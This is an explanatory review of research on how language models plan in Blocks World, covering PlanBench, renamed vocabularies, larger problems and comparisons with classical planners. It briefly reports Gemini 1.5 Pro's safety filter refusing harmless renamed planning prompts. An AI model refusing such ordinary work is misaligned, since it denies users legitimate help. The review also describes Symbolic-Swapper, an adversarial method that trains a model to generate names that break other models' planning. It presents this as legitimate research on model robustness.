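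The researchers' strongest evidence that language models were retrieving plans rather than reasoning was that scores fell sharply when the actions and facts were renamed. But o1-preview's score of 97.8% led them to call it an "approximate reasoner". They guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to choose useful steps of reasoning. They could not check this because OpenAI kept both the training method and the model's reasoning secret.

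They continued to object that o1-preview doesn't guarantee correct plans, whereas Fast Downward's plans are correct by construction. o1-preview got 13 of the standard problems wrong, and a user without a validator could not tell which. The lack of a guarantee matters to anyone relying on the plans, but it doesn't settle whether the model reasons. People's plans aren't guaranteed to be correct either, and 11 of the 50 participants got theirs wrong.

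A high score on the standard problems could come from reasoning, from familiarity with similar problems, or from both. The problems have been public since 2022, and blocks problems with solutions were common in textbooks and on the web long before that. The group says that results on a fixed set can only give an upper bound on a model's performance.

### Newer models and the limits of the set

The group's *PlanBench Static Test Set Leaderboard* lists a score of 99.1% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. R1 failed to solve about five of the 600 problems. It solved only about eight more than o1-preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The standard set can hardly distinguish strong reasoning models any more because their scores are so close to 100%.

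PlanBench can still reveal weaknesses in small models. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models, on 1,664 PlanBench problems. Only 600 were blocks problems with ordinary names. The rest were blocks problems with changed names or came from two other domains, warehouses and deliveries.

| Model | Valid plans on the whole mix |
|---|---|
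| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.1% |

These results put upper limits on some of the models' scores on the standard set, though they are not scores on that set themselves. Even if all the smallest model's valid plans were for ordinary blocks problems, it would have solved only about 7% of those problems. By the same calculation, the 8B model solved at most 71%. Both are well below R1's 99.1%.

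The scoring method also made a large difference in the study. Li and colleagues ran each plan step by step, as VAL does, and compared the result with a simpler method that accepts only the reference plan stored with each problem. The largest model scored 57.1% with the first method and 27.5% with the second, because more than half of its valid plans differed from the reference plan.

Some tests of 2026's larger models have a similar problem. A revised version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but its PlanBench tests leave out the ordinary blocks problems. On Logistics, Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.8% by itself and GPT-5.4 only 49.3%.

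This difference may be smaller than it appears, because another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers by comparing each plan with a reference solution. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the Logistics score varied by 10 percentage points. It may also have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference.

Some newer figures labelled "PlanBench" come from different problems. A chart with that label in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows GPT-5 solving 21 of 45 Blocks World tasks. The data come from *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which used much larger problems from a planning competition. The result therefore does not show that GPT-5 is worse at planning than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved a larger share of the standard PlanBench set in 2024.

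PlanBench's tools can also produce harder or unfamiliar problems. *Search, Fail, Recover*, a July 2026 paper on training models to correct their mistakes, used them to generate 9,132 new tasks with 3 to 12 blocks and plans of 3 to 39 actions. A new set avoids the risk that a model has already seen the exact test problems, and the researchers can choose the number of blocks to suit the models being compared.

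## Tests that change the names in the problem

A model can't have seen a new problem before, but the wording is still familiar. Words such as "stack" and "table" appear in many texts about blocks, and a model may rely on them instead of on the rules in its prompt. Obfuscation removes this help by giving the actions, facts and objects new names. The structure of the problem stays the same, so every valid plan remains valid after a word-for-word translation. Researchers then compare a model's scores on the original and renamed versions.

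A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels. One such planner, Fast Downward, again solved all 600 of PlanBench's standard blocks problems in each of two renamed versions. Most language models have done far worse on the renamed problems.

### One action in three vocabularies

PlanBench's best-known renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the usual terms with unrelated English words. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. In their prompts, Valmeekam and colleagues describe lifting a block from the table in these three ways:

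| | Ordinary names | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up block A | attack object a | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_0 |
| Preconditions | A is clear | province object a | tv30k33pzoulq16w object_0 |
| | A is on the table | planet object a | af9tse23ljclsqad object_0 |
| | the hand is empty | harmony | cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding A | pain object a | a46zhwykn6jvbabk object_0 |

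In all three versions, the action makes its preconditions false.

Mystery Blocksworld also turns put-down into "succumb", stack into "overcome", unstack into "feast" and on into "craves". The Sussman anomaly then starts with c craving a, and the goal is for a to crave b and b to crave c. The six-action plan becomes:

```
feast c from a
succumb c
attack b
overcome b from c
attack a
overcome a from b
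```

Someone who has never heard of the Blocks World could check this plan by applying the rules for each action. But the words wouldn't help them choose the next action, and some are misleading, such as "attack" for an action that requires "harmony".

### The first results, from 2023 and 2024

The table shows how many of the 600 problems each system solved. A dash means that the researchers reported no score.

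| System | Solved example in the prompt | Ordinary names | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | no | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 346 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | no | 356 | 0 | – |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | yes | 284 | 21 | – |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | no | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | no | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | no | 587 | 317 | 224 |

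In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved only one Mystery Blocksworld problem without a solved example, so some of its 26 successes with an example may have come from copying the example's pattern of actions. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a longer example, which gave the state before and after each action and explained why the action was legal. With this example, GPT-4's Mystery score rose from 26 to 54, while its ordinary Blocksworld score rose only from 206 to 214. Writing out the states seems to have helped most when the names carried no information.

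By September 2024, ordinary language models had become much better at the standard problems, but none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4's score of 26 was still the best, although several newer models did much better than GPT-4 on problems with ordinary names. Renaming can also make a model fail for reasons unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer. Its safety filter rated the prompts as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

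To test whether GPT-4 had failed to work out what the words meant, Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation into the prompt. They explained that "province" means that nothing is on top of a block, that "harmony" means an empty hand, and so on for every fact and action. They also suggested solving the problem in terms of blocks, then translating the plan back. Because language models translate well, the researchers expected a model that could combine these steps to close most of the gap between its scores with changed and ordinary names. GPT-4's score rose only to 10%, compared with about 35% for ordinary names.

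Not knowing the meanings therefore explains at most part of GPT-4's difficulty. The test still required more than the ordinary version, because GPT-4 had to translate in both directions and a mistake in either translation would spoil the plan.

The reasoning model o1-preview did much better, solving 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld without an example. The researchers worried that this vocabulary might have been in its training data, so they tested it with new random strings, and it still solved 37.3%. They had also changed the prompt format, which may explain some of the difference between the two scores. Renaming also slowed o1-preview, from 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names to 83 with the Mystery words and 111 with random strings.

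*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop outside the Blocks World. On Logistics, o1-preview solved 94% of the problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. In the Blocks World, the smaller o1-mini solved only 3.5% of the problems when the names were random strings. Renaming also made o1-preview worse at recognizing impossible blocks problems. It identified 16% of them, down from 27%, and called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary names.

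### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Renaming hurt later reasoning models less than earlier ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a comparison across eight planning domains in which GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with ordinary names and 152 after renaming.

One renaming may be much harder than another. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the same 300 four-block problems in 20 different vocabularies. With ordinary names it solved 96%. Its scores with the new names ranged from 5% to 65%, as this selection shows:

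| Vocabulary | Names for pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| Dark magic | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| Nonsense words | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| Law | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| Handling objects | release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
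| Gardening | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

The researchers conclude that replacement words are most harmful when they are related and suggest a different story. The gardening and law vocabularies fit this explanation, but a cooking vocabulary, at 27%, does not. The words for handling objects are especially misleading because "release" means to pick up and "grasp" means to put down.

Another explanation for QwQ-32B's high score with random strings is that it recognized the task as the Blocks World. In its written reasoning, it named the Blocks World and translated the strings directly, using only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other vocabularies. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a version of the renamed test was in its training data. Its results with nonsense words support this suspicion. These words are just as meaningless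 as the strings, but QwQ-32B did not recognize the task and solved less than half as many problems.

The experiment also limited each problem to 24,576 tokens, including the prompt. Successful answers often used most of those tokens, so the limit may have cut off some reasoning that would have led to a valid plan.

The highest Mystery Blocksworld score among these studies is 97.0%, which La Malfa and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 reached only 33.3%. Each figure is an average over three runs of 50 problems, and a language model judged the answers. The study has no scores for the same blocks problems with ordinary names, but it does include two versions of Logistics:

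| Model | Logistics | Logistics with misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 97.5% |

Renaming apparently made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's performance, but GPT-5.4 did far worse on the renamed problems. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, Gemini 3 Flash may have learned the renamed problems in training, since both the original and renamed versions come from PlanBench and have been public for years.

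In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) avoided PlanBench's fixed vocabulary. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model, the same 40 blocks problems five times, with more meaningless names each time.

| Share of action and fact names replaced | Problems solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

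Because the problems were identical, differences in difficulty cannot explain the drop from 27 to 16, but forty problems are too few to measure the drop precisely. The model never refused to answer, and its additional failures came from illegal or badly formed actions. The study also counted a plan as invalid if it used a name outside the new vocabulary, so some failures may have occurred because the model used the old names.

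### A program that searches for difficult names

These researchers all chose their vocabularies by hand or at random. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, instead trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to invent names that make other models fail. They call the result Symbolic-Swapper. The training had two stages:

1. The small model learned to imitate 500 vocabularies, some random and some its own early attempts, that had already caused a reasoning model to fail at least 60% of the time.
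2. It then proposed four vocabularies at a time. A program inserted each one into a planning problem, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, tried to solve the result. The small model earned a reward whenever DeepSeek-V3.2 failed, plus a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals.

In the second stage, another language model read the failed attempts and described which kinds of name had caused confusion. The small model received some of these comments with its next task. Obadinma and Zhu ran a solver on each renamed problem before testing the models, to make sure it still had a solution.

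They used three domains. In Go To Object, an agent walks to an object on a small grid. In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a door. The third was the Blocks World, with problems from PlanBench. The main target was DeepSeek-R1, in a version from May 2025, and they also tested OpenAI's o4-mini and two open reasoning models. These are the blocks results when each model had a single attempt:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names from the untrained small model | Names from Symbolic-Swapper |
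|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91% | 28% | 48% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 21% | 41% | 12% |

Obadinma and Zhu report that the names they substitute can reduce planning performance by over 70%. DeepSeek-R1's score dropped most on Unlock, from 83% to 14%. On blocks, DeepSeek-R1 lost 63% of its original score, and gpt-oss-120b lost 87%.

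In the Blocks World, random English words caused most of the drop in scores. They lowered o4-mini's score by 48 percentage points, and names found by the search lowered it by only four more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The search mattered more on the grid tasks. On Unlock, random words lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 10 points, while names found by the search lowered it by 69.

Some of the invented names are hard to tell apart. In one blocks problem, two blocks were named "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically" and "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests", and the name of one fact also began with "improvisational". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the first action of its plan was illegal and that it might have misunderstood the objects, but it submitted the plan anyway. On average, it wrote about 31,000 tokens per blocks problem with the searched names and 14,000 with the ordinary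 ones.

Obadinma and Zhu also repeated the translation test in a new form. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the everyday meaning of each name, then rewrote the problems with its guesses. Its blocks score rose from 33% to 55%, and o4-mini's rose from 40% to 64%. Both gains are much larger than GPT-4's from the correct translation in 2024, partly because these models no longer had to translate their plans back. However, a language model grading the guesses accepted only about half of them for blocks. The paper concludes that models understand a renamed domain but fail to plan in it. This conclusion fits Go To Object better, where o4-mini recovered 82% of the names and its score rose from 60% to 98%.

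### Do the drops show that models memorize?

Valmeekam and colleagues took the low Mystery scores of ordinary language models as evidence of "approximate retrieval" rather than planning. The argument has three steps:

1. If a model plans from a problem's structure alone, changing the names will not change its score.
2. Changing the names does change its score.
3. The model therefore does not plan from structure alone.

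The first premise is true of Fast Downward, which converts names into internal labels before searching. A language model has to work with the names throughout. It must tell long strings apart, copy them correctly and ignore what the words normally mean. Each of these tasks can cause mistakes even if the model chooses its actions entirely by the rules.

A small drop in accuracy per step can also lower the score a lot. A model that gets each step of a ten-action plan right 99% of the time completes about 90% of its plans, but at 90% per step it completes only about 35%. DeepSeek-R1's score on blocks fell by roughly this much, so a model could lose most of its score while still getting nine out of ten steps right.

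People would probably slow down and make more mistakes too if "release" meant to pick something up. The 2023 study tested people only with ordinary names, so it has no human score to compare with the models' results on Mystery Blocksworld. Without that score, it is hard to say how large a drop would be surprising in a system that reasons.

The second premise holds for most of the models in these studies, but Gemini 3 Flash did equally well on both versions of Logistics. Its score may overstate its ability to handle unfamiliar names, because the best-known renamings are now familiar too. Researchers can reduce this risk by generating new names for each test. They should also use many vocabularies, because QwQ-32B's results show that the same model can look competent or hopeless depending on the vocabulary.

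Even where both premises hold, they don't show that the model only memorizes. It may use the rules and also get help from familiar words, as a person does from a well-labelled diagram. Obadinma and Zhu's results suggest that a model can often solve a problem after failing it once. When they told DeepSeek-R1 that its plan had failed and allowed up to three attempts, its blocks score with the searched names rose from 33% to 76%. Three independent attempts at 33% each would succeed about 70% of the time, so the extra chances may have helped more than the feedback. Either way, the model was able to solve at least some of the problems it had first failed.

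High scores with new names are more informative than low ones. When o1-preview solved 224 problems written in newly generated strings, without an example, it could not have been recalling text that contained those strings. It may have recognized these as Blocks World problems, but only by working out from the rules what each string meant. GPT-4's near-zero scores are harder to interpret, because they could come from a model that relies on retrieval or from one that reasons too unreliably to handle the unfamiliar names.

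Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by recording QwQ-32B's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, whenever it mentioned an action. As the model reasoned, its activity for "attack" became more similar to its activity for "illuminate", the name for the same action in another vocabulary. The researchers then averaged each action's pattern across vocabularies and mixed the result into an early part of the reasoning. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points on average. The model thus seems to form a representation of each action that depends on what the action does as well as on its name, but the small gain does not show how much its planning relies on that representation.

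## Tests on larger problems, compared with classical planners

Other studies add blocks instead of changing the names. Larger problems need longer plans, and a model is less likely to have seen their solutions in training. They are also harder for classical planners, which solve PlanBench's small problems easily. OpenAI's o1-preview had already failed most of a set of larger problems in 2024, but that test also changed the prompt format.

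### The blocks puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, is the best-known study of this kind. It tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles: the Towers of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing and a blocks puzzle.

Their blocks puzzle is not quite the standard Blocks World, because the blocks can stand in only three places. Half of them start in the first place and half in the second, in alphabetical order from the bottom up. The goal is a single stack in the first place in which the two halves alternate. This is the version with four blocks:

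```
Start            Goal

                  A
                  C
 B   D            B
 A   C   -        D   -   -
```

On a table with room for every block, building this tower would take four moves: D to the table, B onto D, C onto B and A onto C. With three places it takes seven. A and B have to leave the first place before D can go there, and B must then have nothing on top of it, because it goes on D next. The solver can move B onto D, A to the third place and B onto A. Then it moves D, B, C and A to the first place, in that order.

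The same procedure works for any even number of blocks. The solver moves all but the bottom block of the first stack onto the second stack, then moves the bottom block to the third place. It then moves the other blocks from the first stack on top of that block, which restores their original order. From there, the solver takes blocks alternately from the second and third places. This takes 2N − 1 moves for N blocks, or 59 for 30 blocks. Anyone who has found the pattern only has to follow it without mistakes.

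Most of the experiments compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, and a simulator ran the moves and accepted any sequence that reached the goal.

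On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both failed completely on large ones. The first version of the paper reported complete failure on the blocks puzzle above 40 blocks, and a revised version reported it at 30 or more. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly far below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how the models' reasoning scales.

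DeepSeek-R1 solved the four-block puzzle in only 44% of its attempts, but it solved 99.1% of PlanBench's standard problems, which have about the same number of blocks, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The puzzle's limit of three places probably accounts for part of it, since the limit nearly doubles the length of the plan and rules out putting every block on the table first. The notation also differs, as each move in the Apple study is written as a block and two numbered stacks.

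The researchers also ran R1 at temperature zero, so that it always picked the most likely next token. Its accuracy then dropped to zero at four blocks. But the puzzle has only one start and goal for each number of blocks, and a model at temperature zero gives essentially the same answer every time, so this score amounts to one wrong answer to one problem.

### Which of the replies concern blocks

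The paper set off a public argument about whether reasoning models reason. In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits the reply mostly to the language model Claude Opus. Most of its objections are about puzzles other than the Blocks World.

Neither output limits nor the buildup of rare errors explains why the models failed at 30 blocks. The objection about output limits concerns the Towers of Hanoi, where the number of moves doubles with each disk. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks would exceed 64,000 tokens, but a 59-move solution for 30 blocks needs only about 600. Lawsen adds that even rare errors ruin a very long answer. A model that gets 99.9% of its tokens right has practically no chance of writing 10,000 without an error, but it would write 600 without one about 55% of the time.

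The most damaging objection is that the Apple researchers counted failures on unsolvable river-crossing puzzles against the models. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The blocks puzzle does not have this flaw, because the procedure above solves it at every even size.

Only one of Lawsen's points applies to the blocks puzzle. The prompt required the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instructions might have searched for a shortest plan, which is NP-hard in general, when a longer plan would have passed. The objection is fair, but it is hard to tell how much it matters. The blocks in this puzzle follow a regular pattern, so finding a good plan doesn't require the difficult choices behind the NP-hardness proof. The revised version of the Apple paper drops the minimum requirement and still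 reports a collapse.

Later in 2025, a replication titled *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues) also left out the blocks puzzle. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other two disputed puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and river crossing. The model still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight disks when asked for the solution a few moves at a time, so output limits were not the whole explanation. It solved river crossings with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed.

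The replies therefore leave the blocks result mostly intact, but it covers only how models from early 2025 handled one unusual family of puzzles, with a single problem at each size.

### New competition problems with up to 477 blocks

The Apple study did not include a classical planner. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine language models of the same period with Fast Downward on 93 problems, 20 of them blocks problems from the 2000 competition. The planner had ten minutes per problem and solved all but two, neither of which involved blocks. The best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%. Blocks were among their better domains, but Goebel and Zips could not tell whether this came from reasoning or from having seen such problems in training.

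Corrêa and colleagues made a harder test and repeated it as new models appeared. They revised their paper in May 2026. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the problems. The blocks problems have between 5 and 477 blocks.

Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per problem. The prompt contained two solved examples from other domains, so the model had no blocks plan to copy. It also included a short checklist, which reminded the model, for example, that every action must be legal at the point where it occurs in the plan. The models could not write a program, call a planner or use any other tool. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted.

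| System | All 360 problems | The 45 blocks problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 19 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 21 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best planner, both overall and on blocks. The margins are small, and another random set of 360 problems could easily reverse a lead of 11. Language models' improvement over time is much larger than any sampling error. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems, and the first reasoning models to approach a planner's total appeared in 2025.

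GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of problems, but they did well in different domains. In the Rovers domain, where vehicles collect samples and take pictures on another planet, LAMA solved 34 problems and GPT-5 only 14. In Spanner, GPT-5 solved all 45 problems and LAMA solved 15. An agent in Spanner has to collect enough spanners on its way to a gate, where it must tighten several nuts. Each spanner can be used only once, and the agent cannot walk back for more. If a planner ignores delete lists, one spanner appears to be enough, because spanners never wear out in the simplified problem. Someone reading the rules can easily see that the agent should pick up every spanner on the way.

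The blocks results also need careful interpretation. Any valid plan counts, so the table-first method is enough for all 45 problems, and it takes at most 1,908 actions for 477 blocks. A model that has learned this method from textbooks has an advantage over LAMA, which isn't given this method and has to search.

The model still has to carry out the method, which GPT-4 had failed to do with five blocks. The 2025 models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 actions across the eight domains. A model that got each action right 99% of the time would complete a plan that long less than once in a hundred attempts, so these models must have been far more reliable than that on the problems they solved.

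Bohnet and colleagues later wrote that language models produced valid plans for 477-block problems, with up to 1,194 actions. But in the paper they cite, 477 is the number of blocks in the largest problem in the set, and 1,194 is the length of the longest blocks plan that LAMA found.

### The same problems in random strings

Corrêa and colleagues also gave the models all 360 problems with every name replaced by a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, down from 245, and fell slightly behind the best planner, which stayed at 234. GPT-5's total dropped much more, by 53.

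The first round of tests gave these results on blocks alone:

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 28 |
| LAMA | 28 | 28 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved seven more of the 45 Blocks World problems when the words in them were renamed. The difference could be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model depended on words like "stack" and "table". Across all eight domains, the model wrote considerably more reasoning for the renamed problems it solved. More careful reasoning may have made up for the missing words.

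The models can also recognize a disguised Blocks World problem, as QwQ-32B did in the experiments with 20 vocabularies. They can then use what they learned about Blocks World in training, so the test no longer shows how they would plan in an unfamiliar domain.

### What the plans cost

LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and had up to 30 minutes per problem. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues therefore describe the models as orders of magnitude less efficient than planners, even where they solve as many problems.

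The gap in cost has narrowed. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents for each of 720 problems, counting both versions. In 2024, o1-preview cost 42 cents for each problem with three to five blocks. GPT-5 always answered within half an hour, which was also the planners' time limit.

### Can a model find the shortest plan?

All these tests accept any valid plan. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested how close Gemini 3 Pro's plans come to the shortest possible. A problem may have hundreds or thousands of blocks, but the goal involves only a few "target" blocks, which the solver has to dig out and usually stack into a new tower.

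The problems form four series:

- **High Towers:** twelve towers grow from about 10 blocks each to almost 1,000, and the solver has to reach a single target.
- **Harvest:** the towers stay between 5 and 8 blocks high, but their number grows from 4 to 207. Each contains one target.
- **Grand Challenge:** the number of towers, their height and the number of targets all grow together, up to 98 towers of more than 50 blocks with 21 targets.
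- **Interleaved Harvest:** each tower contains two targets, and the goal tower mixes targets from all the towers.

Computing the length of a shortest plan is NP-hard in general, so the researchers chose problems for which a formula gives it. In the series with several targets but only one per tower, the shortest plan has

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

actions. Here T is the set of targets, |T| is their number, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. The sum runs over all the targets.

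Suppose three targets have 3, 2 and 4 blocks on top of them. Removing those nine blocks takes 18 actions, because each block needs one action to lift it and one to put it on the table. The target at the bottom of the new tower can stay where it is, because the goal doesn't specify what it stands on. Lifting and stacking the other two targets takes 4 more actions, for a total of 22.

No plan can be shorter, since each of these eleven blocks has to move at least once. The formula needs a small correction for High Towers. With one target it always gives an even number, but the listed optimal lengths are all odd, presumably because the plan ends with the target in the hand.

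### Why these shortest plans are easy to find

The worked example also shows that the solver never has to choose which deadlocked blocks to set aside, the choice that makes optimal planning NP-hard. Only targets have to end up on other blocks, and no target starts above another, so deadlocks are impossible and no block has to move twice.

To find the shortest plan, a solver only has to clear each target, in any order, move nothing else, and build the tower from the bottom up. The hard part is tracing the towers through the scrambled problem file to find which blocks are in the way. This is a demanding test of reading and bookkeeping, but it has none of the difficulty that optimal blocks planning is known for.

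Interleaved Harvest looks harder, since one target covers another. The researchers give a similar formula for it, which sums twice the depth of the lower target in each tower and adds two actions per tower. This again allows one move per block, so the solver must move each upper target straight onto the growing goal tower when it reaches it, without putting it on the table first. The series therefore contains no deadlocks either, but the solver now has to coordinate its work on different towers.

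### How often Gemini's plans were optimal

The paper's summary says that the models track the optimal length "with near-perfect precision". Its text also says that Gemini 3 Pro solved only 21% of the Harvest problems optimally. The detailed results in the appendix explain how both can be true:

| Series | Problems | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 |
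| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 |

The 21% is 9 of all 43 Harvest problems, including the 29 for which Gemini found no valid plan. "Near-perfect" refers only to the valid plans. In the three series with at most one target per tower, 38 plans were optimal, which is 88% of the 43 valid plans but 31% of all 124 problems. The text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest series, which matches neither 14 out of 43 nor 18 out of 50.

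The share of solved problems is low partly because each series continues far beyond what the model can do, so the sizes of the problems Gemini solved are more informative. It found an optimal plan of 536 actions for a Grand Challenge problem with 52 towers, and an optimal plan of 766 actions for a Harvest problem with 104 targets. In the Grand Challenge, it solved every problem that required fewer than about 500 actions, but only one that required more.

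Five of Gemini's 17 invalid answers there had the optimal number of actions. In those cases it had probably worked out the right plan and then made a slip in writing it down, such as naming the wrong block. In other cases it failed completely, such as when it wrote 16 actions for the largest Harvest problem, which needs 1,614.

With two targets per tower, Gemini found valid plans about as often as with one, but its plans were optimal for only 5 of the 50 problems (10%). Most of its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than optimal. For eight towers, the shortest plan has 84 actions, and LAMA found a plan of that length. Gemini used 110 actions, which is more than the 98 needed by a simple solver that puts every covering block on the table before building anything.

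### Blocks as a graph

To test whether Gemini relied on its knowledge of blocks, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as changes to a graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows. An arrow from one point to another means that the second block stands on the first. Every part of the Blocks World has a counterpart:

| Blocks World | Graph version |
|---|---|
| The table | A root point with any number of arrows |
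| The hand | A transfer point with room for one arrow |
| A clear block | A "leaf", a point with no outgoing arrows |
| unstack, put-down | Detach a leaf from its parent, attach it to the root |
| pick-up, stack | Detach a leaf from the root, attach it to another leaf |

Gemini found almost as many valid plans for the graphs as for the blocks: 14 compared with 16 in the Grand Challenge, 13 compared with 14 in Harvest, and 14 compared with 13 in High Towers. It failed on some easy graphs whose blocks versions it had solved. It also solved some very large graphs whose blocks versions it had failed to solve, including the largest Grand Challenge problem, for which its plan had 1,284 actions.

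The researchers see this as evidence of real reasoning about structure. It is at least good evidence that the model doesn't need the word "block". But the graph version is easier to interpret than random strings or Mystery Blocksworld, because words like "leaf", "parent" and "detach" describe the new rules accurately, and programmers routinely use them for structures that work this way.

### What Gemini's reasoning looks like

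Google shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning and its length in tokens. In one summary, Gemini traces the blocks on top of a target called b3, lists all seven in order, does the same for a second target, b16, and then writes the actions. Gemini refers to "the stack" throughout, although the file contains only scattered facts.

The length of Gemini's reasoning grows steadily, by about 47 tokens for each action in the optimal plan. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini simulates the problem step by step in its reasoning. They also consider whether it stores the towers internally as a kind of map, which would let it look up what is on top of a block without scanning the whole list. They find more support for the simulation but cannot rule out that the model does both.

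A model that merely drafted its plan a few times before answering would show the same steady growth, because writing one action takes roughly ten tokens. The summary is better evidence, because it shows the model working out which blocks are in the way before it plans. But a summary is not the reasoning itself, and the paper prints only one in full.

### One minute or thirty

The DeepMind paper presents its results as better than those of classical planners. The classical planner LAMA solved 7 of the 33 problems in Grand Challenge, 5 of the 43 in Harvest and 2 of the 48 in High Towers. A planner that guarantees optimal plans solved only the smallest High Towers problem, which takes five actions.

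Both planners had 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues had allowed 30 minutes. The short limit can lower LAMA's scores by reducing the number of problems it solves and by making its plans longer, since the version in the DeepMind study keeps searching for shorter plans after it finds one. LAMA returned a 94-action plan for a Harvest problem that needs 70 actions, and it might have found a shorter plan with more time.

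The problems' design also disadvantages planners like LAMA, which list every possible action before searching. The first High Towers problem that LAMA failed has about 600 blocks and some 720,000 possible actions, but the solution uses only 69 actions and leaves most blocks in place. LAMA may have spent much of its minute preparing to search. This explanation fits Harvest less well. LAMA first failed there with only about 190 blocks, so the search itself was probably the obstacle.

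A fair reading is that Gemini 3 Pro, with no time limit, beat two general planners that had one minute each. The comparison did not include the method that the researchers used to compute the optimal plan lengths. That method could also produce a shortest plan for every problem in the test almost immediately.

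## Experiments on prompting, training and reasoning traces

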